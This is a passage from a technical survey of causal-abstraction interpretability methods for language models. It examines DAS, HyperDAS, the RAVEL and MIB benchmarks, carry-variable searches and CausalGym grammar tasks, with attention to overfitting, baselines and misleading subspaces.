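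A possible explanation is that layer 7 mostly encodes which entity the prompt is about, and later layers look up the attribute. The search can then fit directions that happen to sort the training entities by attribute but don't sort new ones. *RAVEL* also trained linear classifiers on layer 7, and their accuracy fits this account. On new templates with familiar entities, they get nearly everything right, including the pronunciation of verbs and the birth years of laureates. On new entities, they get 78% for a city's country, 1% for birth years and 0% for pronunciation. High accuracy on familiar entities is expected, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights per class can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred entities.

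We can't tell from the table whether the layer or the type of entity is responsible, because the two vary together. The choice of pairs also matters, because a held-out test on new templates can miss a failure that a test on new entities reveals.

### Layer, token and rank

The appendix to *RAVEL* describes tuning on the development set and using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. The main text instead describes searching every layer and reporting the highest Disentangle score on the test set, which would inflate the results a little.

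For a city's country, MDAS reaches a fairly high Cause from layer 8 onwards. Iso is only about 0.5 at layer 8 and rises to 0.8 by layer 16, where Disentangle peaks. So the layer where a swap first changes the answer is too early to separate the country from the other attributes. Scoring a sweep only on the target attribute would give no reason to choose layer 16.

The ranks were 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, out of 4,096 dimensions. Higher ranks generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. For most attributes 512 or 2,048 gave the best Disentangle score, although MDAS already did well with about 4% of the dimensions. At rank 512 the search has 1.8 million free parameters, while the split by entity leaves 400 cities for training, however many pairs are made from them.

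*RAVEL* searches only the last token of the entity's name because earlier work suggests that the model gathers information about the entity there. Patching the whole vector at this token gives a Disentangle score of 40.5% on new entities. This score is the average of Cause and Iso, so the two add up to 81%, and patching produces the source's answer on at most 81% of questions on average. The remaining information must reach the answer by another route, perhaps from earlier tokens of the name. No subspace at the last token can capture that information, and *RAVEL* recommends that later work search other tokens.

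### A second network that picks the tokens

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output sets the parameters of something else. Here, the output sets the tokens and the subspace for each swap. The researcher still chooses the layer and the rank.

The hypernetwork is a transformer with eight blocks. It reads a description of the target, such as "the country of a city", and its attention heads can also read the frozen model's activations at every layer for both the base and the source. It condenses all this into one vector e.

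The next step scores every combination of a base token b and a source token c, using e and the two tokens' activations at the chosen layer. Each base token also has the option of no intervention. The scores become weights G between 0 and 1, and the activation to swap in at token b is a weighted average:

h̃_b = G(b, none)·h_b + Σ_c G(b, c)·h_c

where h_b comes from the base and each h_c from the source. The weights make the choice of token smooth, so gradient descent can adjust it, much as the soft mask does for the rank in Boundless DAS. For testing, each weight becomes 0 or 1, and a pair of tokens counts only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column. With the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", the hypernetwork might pair the last token of Vienna with Paris.

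The subspace starts from one learned matrix V₀ with orthonormal columns. A small network turns e into a vector v, and a reflection then adapts the matrix:

V = (I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv))·V₀

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of V stay orthonormal. The swap is the usual one, with h̃_b in place of the source activation.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B at rank 128, after trying ranks from 32 to 2,048. They trained one hypernetwork for each type of entity and compared it with MDAS at the last token of the name. The table gives each method's result at its best layer between 10 and 15. The symmetric version, explained below, must treat base and source tokens alike.

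| Entity type | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso | HyperDAS Cause | HyperDAS Iso | Symmetric Cause | Symmetric Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 | 59.2 | 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 | 47.1 | 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 94.8 | 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 82.9 |

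The average Disentangle score rises from 76.0% with MDAS to 84.7% with HyperDAS. Most of the gain comes from cities and verbs. For laureates and occupations, the Cause score doesn't improve, so a better choice of tokens didn't make the swap change more answers. The paper reports a score of 80.7% for a single hypernetwork covering all five types, but that hypernetwork's ten separate scores average 81.7%.

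MDAS does far better on verbs here than it did in Llama2-7B. The model, the layers and the set of attributes all changed, so it is unclear which change made the difference, but layer 7 may have been a poor choice.

### Does the hypernetwork find the answer or write it?

A search this flexible could produce the right answers without finding how the model stores them. Sun and colleagues found two such shortcuts in their own method.

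The first shortcut is to skip the swap whenever the answer should stay the same. Suppose the base asks for the country of Vienna and the instruction is to find the latitude. The correct answer is still Austria. A hypernetwork with access to the whole question can detect the mismatch and skip the swap, which gives it a high Iso without separating the two attributes. Sun and colleagues therefore hide the attribute and every later token in the base from the hypernetwork, because unchanged pairs only test the subspace if the search can't distinguish them from pairs whose answer should change.

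The second shortcut comes from the weighted average. Without a penalty, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the source's name into most of the base tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore penalized source tokens whose weights added up to more than one, increasing the penalty from zero during the second half of training. Too strong a penalty made things worse, because the hypernetwork then blended all the source activations. On occupations, versions with no penalty, a moderate one and an excessive one all scored about 94% with the soft weights. The version with the excessive penalty failed completely when the weights were rounded so that each base token took its values from a single source token. Since the soft scores were about the same for all three versions, only the score after rounding counts as evidence.

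Even with these safeguards, the chosen tokens are hard to interpret. For three-token city names, the hypernetwork reads from the last token of the source in at least 95% of cases but usually writes to the second-to-last token of the base. If a concept has one location, the hypernetwork should read and write at the same position. The symmetric version enforces this by randomly swapping the roles of the two activations when it scores them. It uses the last token for both, and its Disentangle score on cities is slightly higher, so the mismatched positions were not needed for a good score. But the symmetric version does badly on verbs, and when one hypernetwork covers all types, its Cause score falls to between 2% and 22%, which is close to having no effect.

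The hypernetwork always reads from the name in the source, but where it writes in the base also depends on the layer. It writes to the name at layer 15, to scattered tokens (including the start-of-text token) at layer 7, and often to punctuation in JSON prompts at layer 29. These may be positions where a swap can control the answer, rather than positions where the model stores the attribute.

The formula for the subspace raises a further problem. A reflection leaves every vector perpendicular to v unchanged, so it can replace at most one of the 128 dimensions of the original subspace. Any two subspaces that the same hypernetwork produces therefore share at least 126 dimensions. Sun and colleagues find that the vectors v form a cluster for each attribute, and suggest that different attributes have different subspaces. That is true in a narrow sense, but the subspaces for country and language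 can differ in only two directions each. Most of what the two swaps carry is the same, unless they also use different tokens. (The vectors for latitude and longitude are especially similar, which fits the difficulty *RAVEL* had with that pair.)

The direction v also isn't fixed for an attribute, because it depends on the activations of each base and source. Ordinary DAS has to use the same directions for every pair. A hypernetwork could pick a direction that pushes towards "France" for one pair and "Japan" for another, which would steer the model rather than locate a variable.

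In one ablation, Sun and colleagues removed the connections through which the hypernetwork's blocks read the model's activations, so that v could depend only on the description. On cities, Disentangle fell from 82.4% to 76.1%, still about nine points above MDAS, so more than half of the advantage remains without a subspace tailored to each pair. Another ablation removed the subspace and swapped whole activations, which gave a Cause of 0.8% and an Iso of 97.4%. The hypernetwork had learned to leave the base unchanged, which is about the best it can do when every swap transfers all of the city's attributes at once.

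The most serious gap is that the held-out test contains no new entities. The training and test prompts are disjoint, but the training set contains all 3,552 cities and 928 laureates in *RAVEL*, as well as every entity of the other types. A network of this size could memorise which country each city belongs to and use that to choose its swaps. Testing the network on unseen cities would check for this, as would training it on a model that doesn't know the facts.

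### Sources that give away the rest of the answer

Having a varied supply of sources mattered more than carefully matching each source to its base, at least at the site in Gemma-2-2B where Muratore and Mathis tested this. They used a multiple-choice task in which the variable is the position of the correct option. The search reached 91.4% with the benchmark's own pairs, and 90.1% when they shuffled which source went with which base and recomputed the correct answers. With the model's own answer distribution as the target, the difference was less than 0.1 points. The score fell to 84.2% when they drew the sources from the 108 base prompts instead of the benchmark's separate source prompts, and rose to 90.8% when they allowed all 383 usable prompts as sources.

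Matching can even do harm if it makes the source too similar to the desired result. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a small recurrent network that reads an English word as a sequence of phonemes (speech sounds) and then repeats it. They used a variant of DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position in the word.

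In one example, Momeni and colleagues change the third phoneme of "plant", so the network should repeat "plint". They choose a source that matches the target only at the position under test and draw its other phonemes at random. Here the source is "crisp", which shares only its third phoneme, the vowel, with "plint". If the source were "plint" itself, copying the entire state would succeed, so the pair would provide no information about position. A source such as "flint" would still supply most of the answer. They also try subspaces that each cover two neighbouring positions. Two of these include the third phoneme, one covering positions two and three and the other positions three and four, and the swap replaces both. The source must then match the target at positions two, three and four, as "flinch" does with "plint".

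This design combines the two requirements that *RAVEL* tests with separate prompts. The network has to produce the whole word, so a swap passes only if the third phoneme changes and the others stay the same. Copying everything from "crisp" fails because it gives "crisp". A question about a city's continent can't test both requirements, because the answer is one word and copying everything from Tokyo also gives the predicted answer. The unchanged pairs therefore have to test whether other facts stay the same.

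With these sources, the search for single positions produced the right word for 0% of made-up targets and 10.2% of real ones. The search for two neighbouring positions succeeded on 17.3% and 22.7%. An edit that adds a vector for the new phoneme, scaled and rotated according to its position, succeeded on 72.3% and 92.7%. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't keep positions in separate subspaces. However, the same two searches reached 56.8% and 70.4% on edits from one real word to another, so the evidence is less one-sided than the earlier figures suggest.

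## Addition and multiple-choice questions: learned subspaces against whole-vector patching

A learned subspace's score is easier to judge next to the scores of simpler swaps on the same pairs. Mueller and colleagues make this comparison in the causal-variable track of MIB and find that a subspace clearly helps on some tasks, whole-vector patching does just as well on others, and no method works on one.

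### Five methods on the same pairs

The track covers five tasks. Two of them, the facts about cities and the indirect object task, come from earlier studies. The other three are multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, school-level science questions from the ARC test, and two-digit addition. Every question has fixed counterfactual inputs, so all methods use the same pairs. Mueller and colleagues drop any pair that includes an input the model gets wrong.

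The data includes training and validation sets, a public test set for checking results, and a private test set for scoring leaderboard submissions.

| Task | Questions for training, validation and each test | Training pairs | Variables and rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colours | 110, 50 and 50 | about 300 | Position of the correct option (16), its letter (half the stream) |
| Science questions | 2,251, 570 and 1,188 | about 9,000 | The same |
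| Addition | 34,400, 4,920 and 1,000 | about 30,000 | Carry (16) |
| Indirect objects | 10,000, 10,000 and 1,000 | about 30,000 | Position and identity of the repeated name (32) |
| City facts | 100,000, 16,000 and 1,000 | about 30,000 | Continent, country and language (an eighth of the stream) |

The full benchmark has about 75,000 arithmetic problems, but this track leaves out subtraction.

The paper compares DAS with whole-vector patching and with three methods that learn a mask to select which parts of the activation to swap. The first selects among single coordinates of the activation, which the paper calls neurons. The second selects among principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The third selects among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.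 Like DAS, the masks are trained on the high-level model's predictions, but only DAS also learns the directions during this training.

For multiple-choice questions and addition, the searches cover every layer of the residual stream at two tokens. One is the last token of the prompt. The other is the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and the last token of the second number in addition.

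### The correct option's position and its letter

The high-level model for multiple choice finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base describes a brown box and lists brown last among options A to D, so the answer is D. The table shows the expected result of a swap with each of three possible sources.

| Change in the source | Source's answer | Prediction if the position moves | Prediction if the letter moves |
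|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is now second | B | B | B |
| Letters are now E, Z, F and L | L | D | L |
| Both changes | Z | B | Z |

The published scores average over sources of all three kinds. A method that swaps nothing therefore gets 0% for the letter and about 33% for the position, because the answer stays at D when only the letters change. A method that copies the source's answer gets 100% for the letter and also about 33% for the position.

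Each cell below gives the average IIA over layers, then the IIA at the best layer, in percent. At each layer, the score comes from the better of the two tokens.

| Variable, task and model | Whole vector | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, colours, Gemma-2-2B | 61 / 100 | 84 / 99 | 57 / 96 | 73 / 90 | 95 / 97 |
| Letter, colours, Llama-3.1-8B | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 65 / 99 | 80 / 99 | 94 / 100 |
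| Letter, colours, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 35 / 99 | 46 / 94 | 22 / 76 | – | 86 / 95 |
| Letter, science, Gemma-2-2B | 63 / 100 | 82 / 99 | 78 / 98 | 70 / 89 | 88 / 94 |
| Letter, science, Llama-3.1-8B | 68 / 100 | 85 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 74 / 94 | 88 / 99 |
| Position, colours, Gemma-2-2B | 44 / 77 | 63 / 84 | 52 / 81 | 51 / 65 | 77 / 93 |
| Position, colours, Llama-3.1-8B | 46 / 68 | 66 / 73 | 53 / 74 | 58 / 65 | 77 / 91 |
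| Position, colours, Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 49 / 99 | 60 / 99 | 54 / 100 | – | 78 / 100 |
| Position, science, Gemma-2-2B | 43 / 74 | 63 / 80 | 64 / 81 | 54 / 70 | 76 / 88 |
| Position, science, Llama-3.1-8B | 47 / 72 | 69 / 82 | 72 / 83 | 55 / 67 | 74 / 84 |
| Carry, addition, Gemma-2-2B | 29 / 35 | 33 / 43 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 44 | 31 / 35 |
| Carry, addition, Llama-3.1-8B | 35 / 45 | 47 / 58 | 37 / 56 | 38 / 55 | 54 / 65 |

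For the answer letter, DAS never does better than whole-vector patching at the best layer and sometimes does worse, scoring 94% for Gemma on science questions. Whole-vector patching is bound to succeed at the last token of the last layer. Half the residual stream has more than enough dimensions for the directions that decide between 26 letters, so the shortfall probably comes from the search for the subspace.

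DAS has a much higher average over layers, but that isn't obviously good. A model that works out its answer step by step shouldn't hold that answer at every layer. In the earliest layers, the vector at the correct option's token contains little more than the letter itself, so a swap there resembles editing the prompt to label the option Z instead of D. As with the first object in the equality network, replacing part of the input is enough to give the predicted answer, whatever the model does later.

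DAS has a clearer advantage when the target is the correct option's position. At the best layer, it beats whole-vector patching on colour questions by 16 points for Gemma and 23 for Llama, and on science questions by 14 and 12. In Gemma, DAS finds the position in the middle layers, first at the correct option's letter and later at the last token. Whole-vector patching does worse because the vector it replaces also carries the letter.

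Qwen is an exception because whole-vector patching already gets 99% for the position at its best layer. The vector there evidently contains little else that affects the answer. For Llama on science questions, a mask over principal components comes within a point of DAS at the best layer, so a fixed set of directions gives almost all of DAS's 12-point gain over whole-vector patching. Comparing DAS only with whole-vector patching would not reveal this.

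For position, SAE features do worse than the whole vector at the best layer in all four cases. One likely reason is that an autoencoder can't reconstruct an activation exactly, and these swaps keep the unreconstructed part of the base activation, along with any information about position it contains.

For the city facts in Gemma, DAS gets 85%, 67% and 70% for continent, country and language, against 62%, 57% and 56% for whole-vector patching. The gains are smaller for indirect objects, where the benchmark measures the squared error in the predicted logit difference. Swapping whole attention heads gives an error of 2.45 for the name's position and 2.82 for its identity, and DAS lowers these to 2.20 and 2.08. An error of 2.08 means a typical miss of about 1.4, nearly as large as the 1.5 shift in logit difference that changing the name's identity should cause. Some of this error may come from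 the high-level model, which predicts the same logit difference for every sentence that receives the same kind of swap.

### Carries that look like answers

In two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column. With the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Half of the base-source pairs are random. Mueller and colleagues build the other half so that the carry always differs while much of the rest stays the same.

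The built pairs have a serious flaw, because a swap can pass the test on some of them by copying the source's answer. In one of the paper's examples, the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. The base without its carry gives 82, which is also the source's answer. In another, the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 21 + 60, and the base without its carry again matches the source's answer, 81. Momeni and colleagues choose sources that prevent a swap from passing this way.

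Mueller and colleagues saw the effect in Llama. On the built pairs, both DAS and whole-vector patching appeared to find the carry at the last token from the middle layers on, but both failed completely on random pairs. The swaps had probably transferred the answer's tens digit, which always changes with the carry in the built pairs.

A baseline that swaps nothing passes about half of the random pairs, those where the two carries happen to agree, and none of the built ones, so it averages about 25%. A baseline that copies the source's answer passes most of the built pairs and almost none of the random ones, so it averages up to about 50%. Whole-vector patching in Llama peaks at 45%, so it may only be copying the source's answer. DAS reaches 65%, which the paper calls a faint sign of success.

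In Gemma, DAS gets only 35%, the same as whole-vector patching and less than all three masks. This is an exception to the paper's conclusion that DAS is consistently the best method. The models may differ because of how they tokenize numbers, since Llama treats a two-digit number as one token and Gemma splits it into digits. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether either model has a carry variable, or has one that no linear subspace can capture.

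### Do more training pairs mean higher scores?

The scores don't rise with the amount of data. The search for the letter in Llama has rank 2,048, which gives it about 4.2 million free parameters, or roughly 14,000 for each of its 300 training pairs, and it reaches 100% at the best layer. The search for the carry in the same model has about two free parameters per pair and reaches 65%.

Difficulty explains this better than data size does. Where swapping the whole vector already works, many subspaces with half its dimensions should work too. Swapping a random subspace of that size moves each feature about halfway to its source value on average, so a subspace slightly better than random can change the answer. A few hundred pairs may be enough to find such a subspace. But if the model doesn't use a carry, adding more pairs won't reveal one.

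A fairer comparison keeps the variable, the model and the rank fixed. For the position in Llama at rank 16, the search gets 91% after about 300 training pairs on colours and 84% after about 9,000 on science questions. A shortage of data evidently wasn't what limited the search, though this doesn't show that extra data hurts, because the science questions are harder. Training length also differs, with about 40 updates on the colour task (eight passes over its few pairs) and more than 500 for Llama on the science questions.

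The number of examples seems to matter for principal components. On the colour questions, a mask over principal components scores 21 to 27 points lower than a mask over neurons for the answer letter, averaged over layers. On the science questions, the gap is one to four points. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 examples are too few to compute good components.

These comparisons can't settle the question, because the task changes along with the number of pairs. Answering it would require repeating one search with 100, 300, 1,000 and more pairs at the same site and rank. Scores on the small colours task are also noisy. With 50 test questions, the standard error of an IIA near 90% is about four percentage points if each question counts once, so differences of a few points mean little.

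### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

The carry may be hard to find partly because a model passes through several states while computing a sum. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) look for such states in GPT-2 small in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and it answers all 1,000 possible inputs correctly.

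The prompt has the form "X + Y + Z =". Each high-level model has one variable, which can be a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the sum of all three. For example, if the base is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source is 3 + 9 + 7, moving the sum of the first two numbers from the source into the base should give 12 + 8 = 20.

Pîslar and colleagues searched all 12 layers at ranks 64, 128 and 256, training each search on 256,000 pairs. The rank made little difference, but the layer decided which variables they could find:

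- Up to layer 4, the search finds each of the three numbers separately.
- Between layers 4 and 11, it finds every variable except the complete sum only partially. X + Y and Z do best.
- At layer 11, it finds only the complete sum.

The search finds the complete sum perfectly at every layer.

The results were probably stable across ranks because even the smallest rank was larger than necessary. A number from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, and the differences between ten vectors span at most nine dimensions. A code for X + Y needs at most 18 dimensions, since there are 19 possible sums, and a code for the complete sum needs at most 27. Finding the rank at which the search starts to fail would require testing ranks well below 64. Pîslar and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 32, but only for X and the complete sum.

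The site also makes the results by layer harder to interpret. Each swap covers the residual stream at all six tokens, joined into one vector of 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. This prevents information from bypassing the swap through another token, but a successful swap doesn't show which token holds the variable, or even whether the model has computed it.

A high-level model whose only variable is the complete sum can pass every test at layer 1, although the language model hasn't added anything yet. If the subspace carries all three numbers from the source, patching it makes the language model add those numbers and output their sum. Pîslar and colleagues rightly call this high-level model trivial.

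The same problem affects the partial sums. At an early layer, a swap can copy X and Y separately, each from its own token. With the numbers above, the model then adds 3, 9 and 8 and gets 20, as the partial-sum hypothesis predicts. BERT's entailment subspace had the same ambiguity. A successful swap of X + Y is evidence of addition only at a layer where the search can no longer move X or Y alone.

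The middle layers do show some of this pattern, with X + Y and Z easier to find than the other variables. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this is due to token order, because when the model processes Y, X is already in its context but Z isn't. If they are right, X + Y should first appear at the token for Y or the plus sign after it. Repeating the search at each token would test this, but searching the joint site can't.

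Testing the joint site also doesn't reveal why X disappears. At layer 11, the activation at X's own token may still contain X, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt and has almost no layers left to move X there. A failed swap at this layer shows only that X no longer has a separate effect on the answer.

The search is more vulnerable to overfitting on the paper's second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates short logical expressions. There are 64 possible inputs, and the joint site covers 15 tokens. At rank 256, the search has about 2.9 million free parameters, or 704 per training pair. It uses 4,096 training pairs, as many as 64 inputs can form, which leaves little or nothing for a held-out test. The scores for the different hypotheses start to differ only at layer 10. High scores at earlier layers could come from the flexibility of the search as easily as from the network.

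### Finding the inputs on which a swap works

An average IIA of 70% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar and colleagues try to separate these cases by testing each pair of inputs in both directions. They build a graph whose points are inputs, where the line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed and 0.5 if only one does. They then collect inputs for each hypothesis while the average weight stays above a chosen threshold, and assign the remaining inputs to the trivial model.

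At layer 10 in the logic task, single hypotheses explain at most about half of the inputs if every swap has to succeed. Some combinations of two hypotheses explain 75% or 88%. But a method that selects inputs based on which swaps succeeded will find a high-scoring group even if the successes are partly luck. A group is more convincing if a rule can predict which new inputs belong to it.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add such a test in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly and connect two inputs if the swap works in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest group exactly would take too long, so the algorithm starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict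 the group of an unseen input.

The first example is a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are each true half the time. DAS finds the final output almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also finds a site at token 77 in layer 7 with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs there fall into two groups, depending on whether "a and b" is true. When it is false, the output equals c, so a site that holds only c looks as if it holds the output.

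This explanation also predicts the score. Suppose the swap moves only c. If c is true in the source, both the network's answer and the prediction are true. If it is false, they agree only when "a and b" has the same value in base and source. The expected IIA is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 · (1/4 · 1/4 + 3/4 · 3/4) = 0.81

which is close to the observed 0.78. Swapping nothing would get about 0.53. A researcher who saw only the 78% might well have tried a higher rank, but the hypothesis was wrong and the rank was not the problem.

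Li and colleagues repeat the procedure with "a and b" as the variable. An imperfect site at token 78 in layer 5 again splits the inputs into two groups, this time according to a. They conclude that the model computes "(a and b) or c" in that order, rather than by an equivalent formula such as "(a or c) and (b or c)". The result depends on searching single tokens. A joint site could have combined c from token 77 with information about the other two conditions from elsewhere, and the informative 78% score might not have appeared.

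The method also works with whole-vector patching. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis is that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. At layer 15, swaps succeed in both directions for only 24% of pairs. Most of the well-connected inputs have questions about the first three statements or the last one, while swaps fail for questions about the fourth to ninth. A rule based on these positions selects a group with an IIA of 90%. A classifier using SAE features instead raises this to 98%, so position isn't the whole explanation.

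A high score within a group should still be compared with a baseline. In the logic task, every input with "a and b" true has the answer true, so within that group the test passes with any swap or none. Only the other group, where the answer varies with c, provides evidence about the site.

The same objection is more damaging to the third example, which uses MDAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. The held-out IIA is only 14.3%, but the method finds groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. But if base and source share a language, the answer shouldn't change, so a subspace that does almost nothing would also score high. Since swaps between languages mostly fail, this simpler explanation fits the result at least as well.

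### A failed search for the carry

The search for the carry in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* failed on nearly all inputs, so there was little to group. The study compares two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning as well. The searches covered layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 at two positions, just after the previous column and just before the target column. Each search used 1,024 training pairs, 256 tuning pairs and 64 held-out pairs.

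| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rank, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| Predicted answer on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The two searches failed in different ways. In the earlier version, the swap gave the predicted answer on one held-out pair of 64 and damaged other digits in more than a third of cases. In the later version, the swap usually had no effect. It changed the target digit on nine pairs and gave the complete predicted answer on eight, so the search may have found a subspace that works for a few inputs. Eight successes are too few to tell what those inputs have in common.

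The low tuning scores don't rule out overfitting. The tuning pairs were used to compare seeds, and the rotation never trained on them, so an overfitted search would do badly on both the tuning and the held-out pairs. The search had about 4,000 free parameters per training pair, which gave it ample capacity to memorise the training data. The scores do rule out a milder problem, in which a site or seed looks good on the tuning pairs only by chance. Detecting overfitting would require the IIA on the training pairs, which the published table doesn't include.

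The learned ranks are probably weak evidence about the carry. A yes-or-no variable is unlikely to need almost exactly half of the stream in both versions of the model, but two searches that learned little would end there if the mask started at half the stream. This starting value is unconfirmed, and a record of the width during training would show how far it moved. In Wu and colleagues' failed runs on Alpaca, the width fell to zero, so the carry searches may have had a weaker width penalty or none, or too few updates to move the boundary.

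The study also tried whole-vector patching at a different site. It tested 31 layer boundaries and three span lengths on 16 problems, then chose the eight tokens before the target column at layer 27. On 64 new problems, patching these tokens never produced the complete predicted answer, and its average effect on the target digit was close to zero. This makes it less likely that a better subspace at those tokens would have worked, but it provides little evidence about layer 7, where the DAS search took place.

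Linear classifiers predict the incoming carry at the end of the prompt with 71% and 74% accuracy in the two versions, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, their accuracy is only 57% and 61%. Moving the activation along the classifier's direction had no more effect on the answer than moving it along random directions. The activation therefore contains some information about the carry, but these experiments don't show that the model uses it in that form.

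The model might also recover the carry from the text. In a separate experiment on the later version, blocking attention to the step that applies a carry did little more harm than blocking a random step, but blocking the step before it as well did clearly more harm than blocking a random pair. If the same applies to the swaps, changing the carry at one token could have no effect because the model can read or recompute the original value elsewhere.

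The null result therefore leaves several explanations open, and each needs a different check.

| Possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't use a carry | Test other high-level models on the same pairs |
| The carry is at another layer or token | Search the 28 untested layers and more positions |
| The model recovers the carry from other tokens | Swap several tokens together, or block attention to the earlier steps |
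| No linear subspace captures the carry | Try a non-linear map, with an untrained network as a control |
| The search memorised its training pairs | Compare IIA on training and held-out pairs |
| The optimiser failed or the mask barely moved | Plot the loss and width, and repeat the search at fixed low ranks |

The carry search in MIB used about 30,000 pairs and a rank of only 16 and still found little, so a shortage of data is less likely to be the sole explanation. But that search used different models and shorter sums, so the two failures may have different causes. A useful first step would be to run the same code at the last layer on a variable that must be present there, such as the digit the model is about to write. If the search couldn't find that digit either, the search would be at fault, and its failure to find the carry would not be evidence about the model.

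## Grammar and word form: one-dimensional subspaces trained on few examples

The failed search for the carry swapped just over half of the activation's dimensions. Studies of grammar tend to search for a one-dimensional subspace instead, often training on only a few hundred pairs, and repeat the search at every layer and at several positions in the sentence. Each search has only d − 1 free parameters.

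*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) set the pattern for this work with a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. It tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are now old and small, but later studies still copy the paper's training settings.

### Sentence pairs and the log odds-ratio

Each task has a template with slots for interchangeable words. In one pair, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is" and "The authors near the senators" by "are". The two sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and their slots match one to one. The swap takes the source activation from the same slot as the base activation, using the last token if a slot has several.

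The score is a log odds-ratio, which measures how far the swap moves the network from the base's next word towards the source's:

log odds-ratio = log[ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) ] + log[ p_V(y_s | b, s) / p_V(y_b | b, s) ]

Here y_b and y_s are the correct next words for the base b and the source s, p is the network's probability before the swap, and p_V is its probability afterwards. Suppose "is" is 20 times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is 5 times as likely as "is" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 20 × 5 = 100, so the score is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. A score of zero means the swap had no effect. The score has no upper limit, so it keeps rising if a direction shifts the odds further than the source's own activation does.

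For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 pairs and used each in both directions, giving 400 training examples. They trained DAS for one pass over these examples in batches of four, or 100 updates. The test set had 100 examples built the same way, with no overlap with the training set.

Their overall score takes the best slot at each layer and averages over layers. This average makes more sense than MIB's because the target is a feature of the input, and that feature must pass through some token's residual stream at every layer to affect the next word. The feature may still be split between several tokens, in which case no single slot gets the full effect.

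### Control tasks with arbitrary words

DAS has an advantage over the other methods in the benchmark because it trains on the network's output. A linear probe learns to classify activations as singular or plural, and its weights give a direction to swap along. Difference-of-means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Neither uses information about what the network does with the activation.

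To measure how much DAS gains from this, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct next words with "dog" and "give". The sentences and the two classes stay the same, but one class must now lead to "dog" and the other to "give". The network has never learned such a rule, so any success comes from the search's own ability to fit the data. They subtract the score on this control task from the score on the real task and call the difference selectivity. The table gives averages over all tasks.

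| Parameters | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference of means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70 million | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 2.8 billion | 8.88 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 |
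| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the subtraction, DAS leads the probe by 2.8 to 7.1 points across the nine models. Afterwards, DAS leads by only half a point in the smallest model and is level with the probe at 70 million parameters. The probe leads by 0.2 to 1.6 points in models with 160 million parameters or more. In the largest model, DAS goes from leading by 6.5 points to trailing by 1.3.

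DAS can do this with a single direction. The activations already differ between singular and plural, and some other direction in the residual stream will make "dog" more likely and "give" less likely. A vector that combines the two uses the singular-plural difference to switch between the arbitrary words. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP similarly combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Limiting the subspace to one dimension doesn't guard against such a combination, and neither does testing on held-out examples.

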